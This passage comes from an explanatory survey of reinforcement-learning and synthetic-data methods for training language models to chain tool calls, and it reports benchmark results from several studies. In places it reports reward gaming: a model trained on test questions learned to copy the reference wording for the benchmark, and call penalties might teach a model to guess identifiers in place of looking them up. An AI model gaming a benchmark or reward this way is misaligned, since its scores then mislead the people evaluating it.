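$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and makes the outputs in above-average attempts more likely.

*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied both stages to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The model first imitated 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then practised on 343 tasks, such as reading email and updating support tickets. The table shows success rates in percent.

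| Test | Before | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawEval, all three attempts succeed | 14.3 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
| ClawEval, at least one of three succeeds | 39.8 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 21.8 | 32.1 | 33.7 |
| MCP-Atlas (89 tasks) | 12.4 | 23.6 | 28.1 |

On ClawEval, imitation did more to increase how many tasks the model could solve at all, while reinforcement learning did more to make its success consistent. But the starting model was weak. A coding model of the same family and size scored 30.4% on the first measure without any of this training, though it did worse than the trained model on the other three.

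### Synthetic chains to imitate

*Harness-S* (2026) distinguishes changing how a model's training experience is generated from changing what the model learns from it. DiGiT-TC, the method Crouse and colleagues used to produce their cinema and car-loan examples, takes the first approach. People rarely mention every step when they ask for something, so DiGiT-TC generates the calls first and then a request that leaves some of them out.

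1. A language model receives some tool descriptions and writes a sequence of calls. For example, it looks up a film's genre, lists its showtimes and books the first showing, using a reference to the showtimes result.
2. Software keeps the largest group of connected calls. It drops the genre lookup because no other call uses the genre.
3. Software randomly chooses some prerequisite calls to leave unstated. The language model then writes the request, "I want to book a ticket", with the film's title but no mention of showtimes.
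4. The language model predicts the calls again from the request and the tools. If the new sequence lacks any of the argument values in the original, the software discards the example.

No real service runs these calls, so a language model also invents the results. DiGiT-TC then adds some failed calls and some requests that need clarification. The training data uses random strings in place of the tools' names, so a model can't rely on memorised names. A model that imitates the cinema example also learns to guess the showing.

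Crouse and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 examples. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 9.3% to 35.5%, Qwen2.5-7B from 11.5% to 24.5%, and Granite-4.1-3B from 22.5% to 26.6%. One model scored 28.5% with 2,000 examples. Its score fell to 24.5% when every call was explicit in the request, to 25.4% without the check in step 4, and to 23.8% without the simulated errors. Implicit calls, the check and the simulated errors all seem to help, but the differences are too small to rank them.

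Crouse and colleagues expect their method to be less effective than training in a working simulation, where one exists, because invented results cannot reflect the state of a real system.

### The problem with a reward at the end

Suppose a user staying at a hotel in San Diego wants the price of a hire car. The model has to find the hotel's coordinates, search for cars nearby, and use a car's identifier to look up its price. If it looks up the hotel correctly but copies the wrong identifier into the last call, the answer is wrong and the reward is zero. It would also get zero for inventing the coordinates at the start. In OpenForgeRL, every step normally receives the same final reward, so the correct hotel lookup in the first case would get zero too.

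Long chains also make rewards rare. If a model gets each call right 60% of the time, it completes an eight-call chain in about 1.7% of attempts ($0.6^8$). There is a 76% chance that all attempts in a group of 16 fail. Every reward is then the same, so no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from the group.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports this problem in agents that operate a computer, which received a single reward of +1 or −1 for a whole run of up to 50 steps. Training could not reinforce successful calls to the harder tools because the model never made any. One remedy in the paper is a small bonus for each new call that runs successfully and does more than read data.

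Training can also become unstable. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can put too much weight on the tokens that control the structure of a call, until the calls break down. Alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation was more stable than doing both at once.

### Credit for partial success

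The car-hire task comes from *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This is a different group from the one that measured tool necessity. ToolRL studied reward design in 2025, but Cheng and colleagues describe it as work on selecting single steps. Their own reward gives credit for parts of a chain.

They wrote over 100 templates, each listing a sequence of functions and specifying which result supplies which argument. They ran these sequences on Booking.com's live services and stored more than 100,000 responses. To build a task, software picks a stored call, takes the required value from its response, and looks for another stored call that used that value. A language model then writes a request to match the chain. Every chain is therefore valid, and training doesn't depend on live services. However, any call that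 isn't stored returns an error, so the model can lose credit for a sensible alternative.

The first part of the reward scores the $K$ calls that the model makes:

$$R_{\text{atomic}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_{\text{AST}}(k) + R_{\text{sem}}(k)}{2}.$$

$R_{\text{AST}}$ gives a third of a point each for the right function, the right argument names and types, and the right values. $R_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 if the call runs successfully. The second part scores the chain against the $n$ calls in the reference:

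$$R_{\text{orch}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \prod_{j \to i} b_{ji}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model called the same function as in reference call $i$, whatever the arguments, and 0 otherwise. For each call $j$ that call $i$ depends on, $b_{ji}$ is 1 if the model made call $j$ before call $i$, and 0 otherwise. A call therefore earns credit only if everything it depends on came earlier. The total reward is the average of the two parts. The formulas give these scores for the car-hire task.

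| Attempt | $R_{\text{atomic}}$ | $R_{\text{orch}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three calls in order, but the last has the wrong identifier and fails | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Correct hotel lookup, then the model stops | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| No hotel lookup; the other two calls use invented values and fail | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A pass-or-fail reward would give all three attempts zero. The second row suggests why neither part of the reward is enough on its own. A model trained only on $R_{\text{atomic}}$ can get full marks for one correct call, and in practice it made nearly perfect calls but stopped coordinating them. A model trained only on $R_{\text{orch}}$ put its calls in the right order, but the calls often failed.

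To compare the parts of the reward, Cheng and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B on the same 100 questions from ComplexFuncBench. Turn accuracy, the share of steps completed before the first mistake, was 37.5% before training, 32.2% with $R_{\text{atomic}}$ alone, 37.5% with $R_{\text{orch}}$ alone and 52.1% with both. The parts work better together, but they didn't test a pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much partial credit adds.

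The model's training also included the test questions. In one case, it learned to search for "Anime, Tokyo", as in the reference, instead of "Tokyo anime". Matching the reference wording helps on the benchmark but has little to do with chaining tools.

After training on synthetic tasks, Qwen3-8B's score on all 1,000 benchmark questions rose only from 34.4% to 36.4%. That was the best of ten training runs with different methods, amounts of data and learning rates, and the other nine made the model worse. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.4% to 27.1% in its best run.

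Training reduced errors in values copied from earlier results, from 7.9% to 5.6%. Errors in values taken from the user's request were more common, at 14.7% before training and 12.7% after. For this model, reading the request correctly was therefore a bigger problem than passing values between calls.

### Tying the reward to uncertainty

A reward can also target the decision of whether to call a tool. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* found that ordinary GRPO training on these decisions made a model more confident in its mistakes. It measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a response. The perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and 70.2% after, so low perplexity became a much less reliable sign that a decision was right.

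The paper's method, TRUST, compares the perplexity of the correct response $z^{\star}$ with that of a wrong one $z^{-}$, averaged over a group of attempts:

$$m = \overline{\text{PPL}}(z^{-}) - \overline{\text{PPL}}(z^{\star}), \qquad c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right).$$

As in a linear probe, $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the model is equally confident in both responses, $c$ is 0.5. If the wrong response has a perplexity 0.2 higher, $c$ is about 0.88. The reward is

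$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + c\,R_{\text{action}},$$

where $R_{\text{action}}$ is 3 for the right action, 2 for a related one (such as declining instead of asking) and 1 otherwise. Choosing the right action therefore counts for more when the model's confidence already points the right way. With TRUST, the overlap was 35.3%, close to its original level.

The table compares Qwen3-4B before training, after ordinary GRPO and after TRUST. Both versions trained on When2Call's own training questions. All figures are percentages.

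| Measure | Before | GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call: accuracy | 69.4 | 72.5 | 80.8 |
| When2Call: unsupported tool calls | 41.5 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| When2Call: unsupported direct answers | 17.1 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| BFCL: all multi-turn conversations | 52.0 | 22.8 | 49.6 |
| BFCL: a value is missing | 35.0 | 25.0 | 45.5 |
| BFCL: long context | 51.0 | 13.5 | 34.5 |

TRUST avoids most of the drop in performance that GRPO caused on long conversations, but the model was still slightly better at them before any training. The improvement when a value is missing is encouraging, but BFCL's scorer skips the turn where the model should ask for the value, so the score alone doesn't show that it asked.

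The paper gives one example of training helping. In the watchlist case, where a baseline model guessed Apple, the model trained with TRUST asked for the company's name. It called the tools only after the user answered, so Apple was not added to the list.

### Teaching small models to select tools

Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose from 1,419 tools. The model splits a request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

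The reward for splitting the request depends on how highly the search program ranks the right tools. A right tool ranked first earns full credit and one ranked second earns half, while steps that match no needed tool lower the reward. The model separately learns to pick from the candidates, with a reward of 1 for the right tool and 0 for any other.

On 2,124 test requests, the 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools 20.5% of the time before training. Imitation alone raised this to 36.2%, reinforcement learning alone to 35.7%, and the two together to 41.5%. Llama-4-Maverick, the 402-billion-parameter model that wrote the examples for imitation, scored 30.6% with its best prompting method. It dates from April 2025, so these results don't show how the small models would compare with current frontier models.

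The method also leaves out the hardest part of nested calling, because Zhou and colleagues assume that no step needs another step's result. They score only the choice of tools, and they remove any tool that the request did not point to. For a request to move a meeting with the head of sales, this filter could remove the staff directory, which is the kind of unstated prerequisite that DiGiT-TC deliberately creates.

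### Looped models

The methods so far change a model's training data or its reward. A looped model has a different architecture. An ordinary model passes its internal representation through each layer once per token, while a looped model passes it through the same block of layers several times:

$$h^{(t)} = F_\theta\big(h^{(t-1)}\big).$$

The model does more computation without more parameters. Popescu and colleagues tested two such models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which make up to four passes. They fine-tuned these and several ordinary models on the same function-calling data with the same settings. The table shows NESTFUL win rates in percent, with the developers' instruction-tuned versions for comparison.

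| Model | Before fine-tuning | After matched fine-tuning | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 11.0 | 19.1 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 19.0 | 37.1 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 6.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.6 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Ouro-2.6B beat Qwen3-8B, a model three times its size, by 2.6 points. This gap is small enough to be due to chance, and Qwen3-8B matched the full reference sequence more often, on 24.6% of tasks compared with 20.4% for Ouro-2.6B. The smaller model doesn't necessarily use less computation, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much as one pass through 10 billion.

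The matched comparison probably overstates the benefit of looping. Qwen3-4B scored 6.3% after the shared fine-tuning, far below the 29.2% of its developer's version, so the fine-tuning evidently suited Qwen poorly. Ouro and Qwen also differ in their original training, and there is no version of Ouro without looping to compare it with.

A fairer test compares two small models with looped versions that other researchers had made from them. After the same fine-tuning, the looped Llama-3.2-1B scored 32.9% on BFCL's single-turn tasks, while the ordinary version scored 21.4%. The looped OLMo-2-1B scored 41.8%, and the ordinary version 39.1%. But none of these tasks includes a call that depends on another. On NESTFUL, the looped Llama improved with more passes but remained much weaker than Ouro.

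Popescu and colleagues also varied the number of passes in the same trained model. In the task that turns the list 1 to 5 into a string and then adds underscores, Ouro-1.4B made a single call to a nonexistent tool after one pass. After two passes it wrote both calls, but the first still named a nonexistent tool. After three, the whole chain was correct. Win rates on a sample of 500 NESTFUL tasks also rose with the number of passes. Ouro was trained to use up to four passes, so these results show that it benefits from extra passes, but not that an ordinary model using similar compute would do worse.

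### New tools, extra calls and unfamiliar harnesses

A model may learn the particular tools in its training data instead of a general skill. Several of the studies therefore tested models on benchmarks with different tools. The table shows scores in percent.

| Training | Test with new tools | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated reward, Qwen3-8B | BFCL web search | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| | BFCL memory | 17.4 | 21.7 |
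| | BFCL multi-turn | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| DiGiT-TC, Llama-3.1-8B | ACEBench multi-turn | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| | τ-bench retail | 6.1 | 14.7 |
| | τ-bench airline | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| TRUST, Qwen3-4B | ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| Tool selection, Qwen3-8B | Gorilla | 8.0 | 29.9 |
| | TaskBench | 55.3 | 72.8 |

Most scores improved, so the models learned more than a list of tools. The largest gains in tool selection came on Gorilla, where each request needs only one tool. On TaskBench, where requests need several, Llama-4-Maverick scored 80.6%, still higher than the trained model. Gains were smaller or mixed on tests with longer chains, often from a very low starting point. For example, training on travel bookings tripled the web search score, but the model still failed about nine tasks in ten.

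Training can also lead to unnecessary calls, as Zeng and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct answers. The TRUST paper includes a baseline called CM2, which rewards a model for completing a checklist of steps. On When2Call, training with CM2 raised the rate of unsupported tool calls from 16.4% after imitation alone to 75.4%. Adding TRUST reduced the rate to 49.9%, still about three times the rate before reinforcement learning.

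A common remedy is to put a price on calls. OTC, a method from 2025, gives a correct answer a higher reward when the model used fewer calls. The general reward formula in *Tool-to-Self* (2026) instead subtracts

$$\mu \max(0,\, n_{\text{tool}} - n_{\text{max}}),$$

which penalises only calls beyond a set limit. In a nested task, that limit has to leave room for every prerequisite, or the model may learn to guess an identifier to save a lookup.

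Behaviour learned in one harness can fail in another, as when gpt-oss-120b called an undefined editing tool. *Orchard* (2026) tested models trained to repair software. They fixed 53.5% to 57.9% of faults in the harness used in training, but 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. The paper attributes the drop to the harnesses' different formats for calls and results and different conventions for each turn, and recommends training in several harnesses.

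Yu and colleagues used OpenForgeRL to train a model in four harnesses, including Codex and a simple ReAct loop. They found that training carried over between similar harnesses, though some were much harder to learn than others. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at checking its own work and finishing multi-step plans, but it remained weak at recovering from errors.
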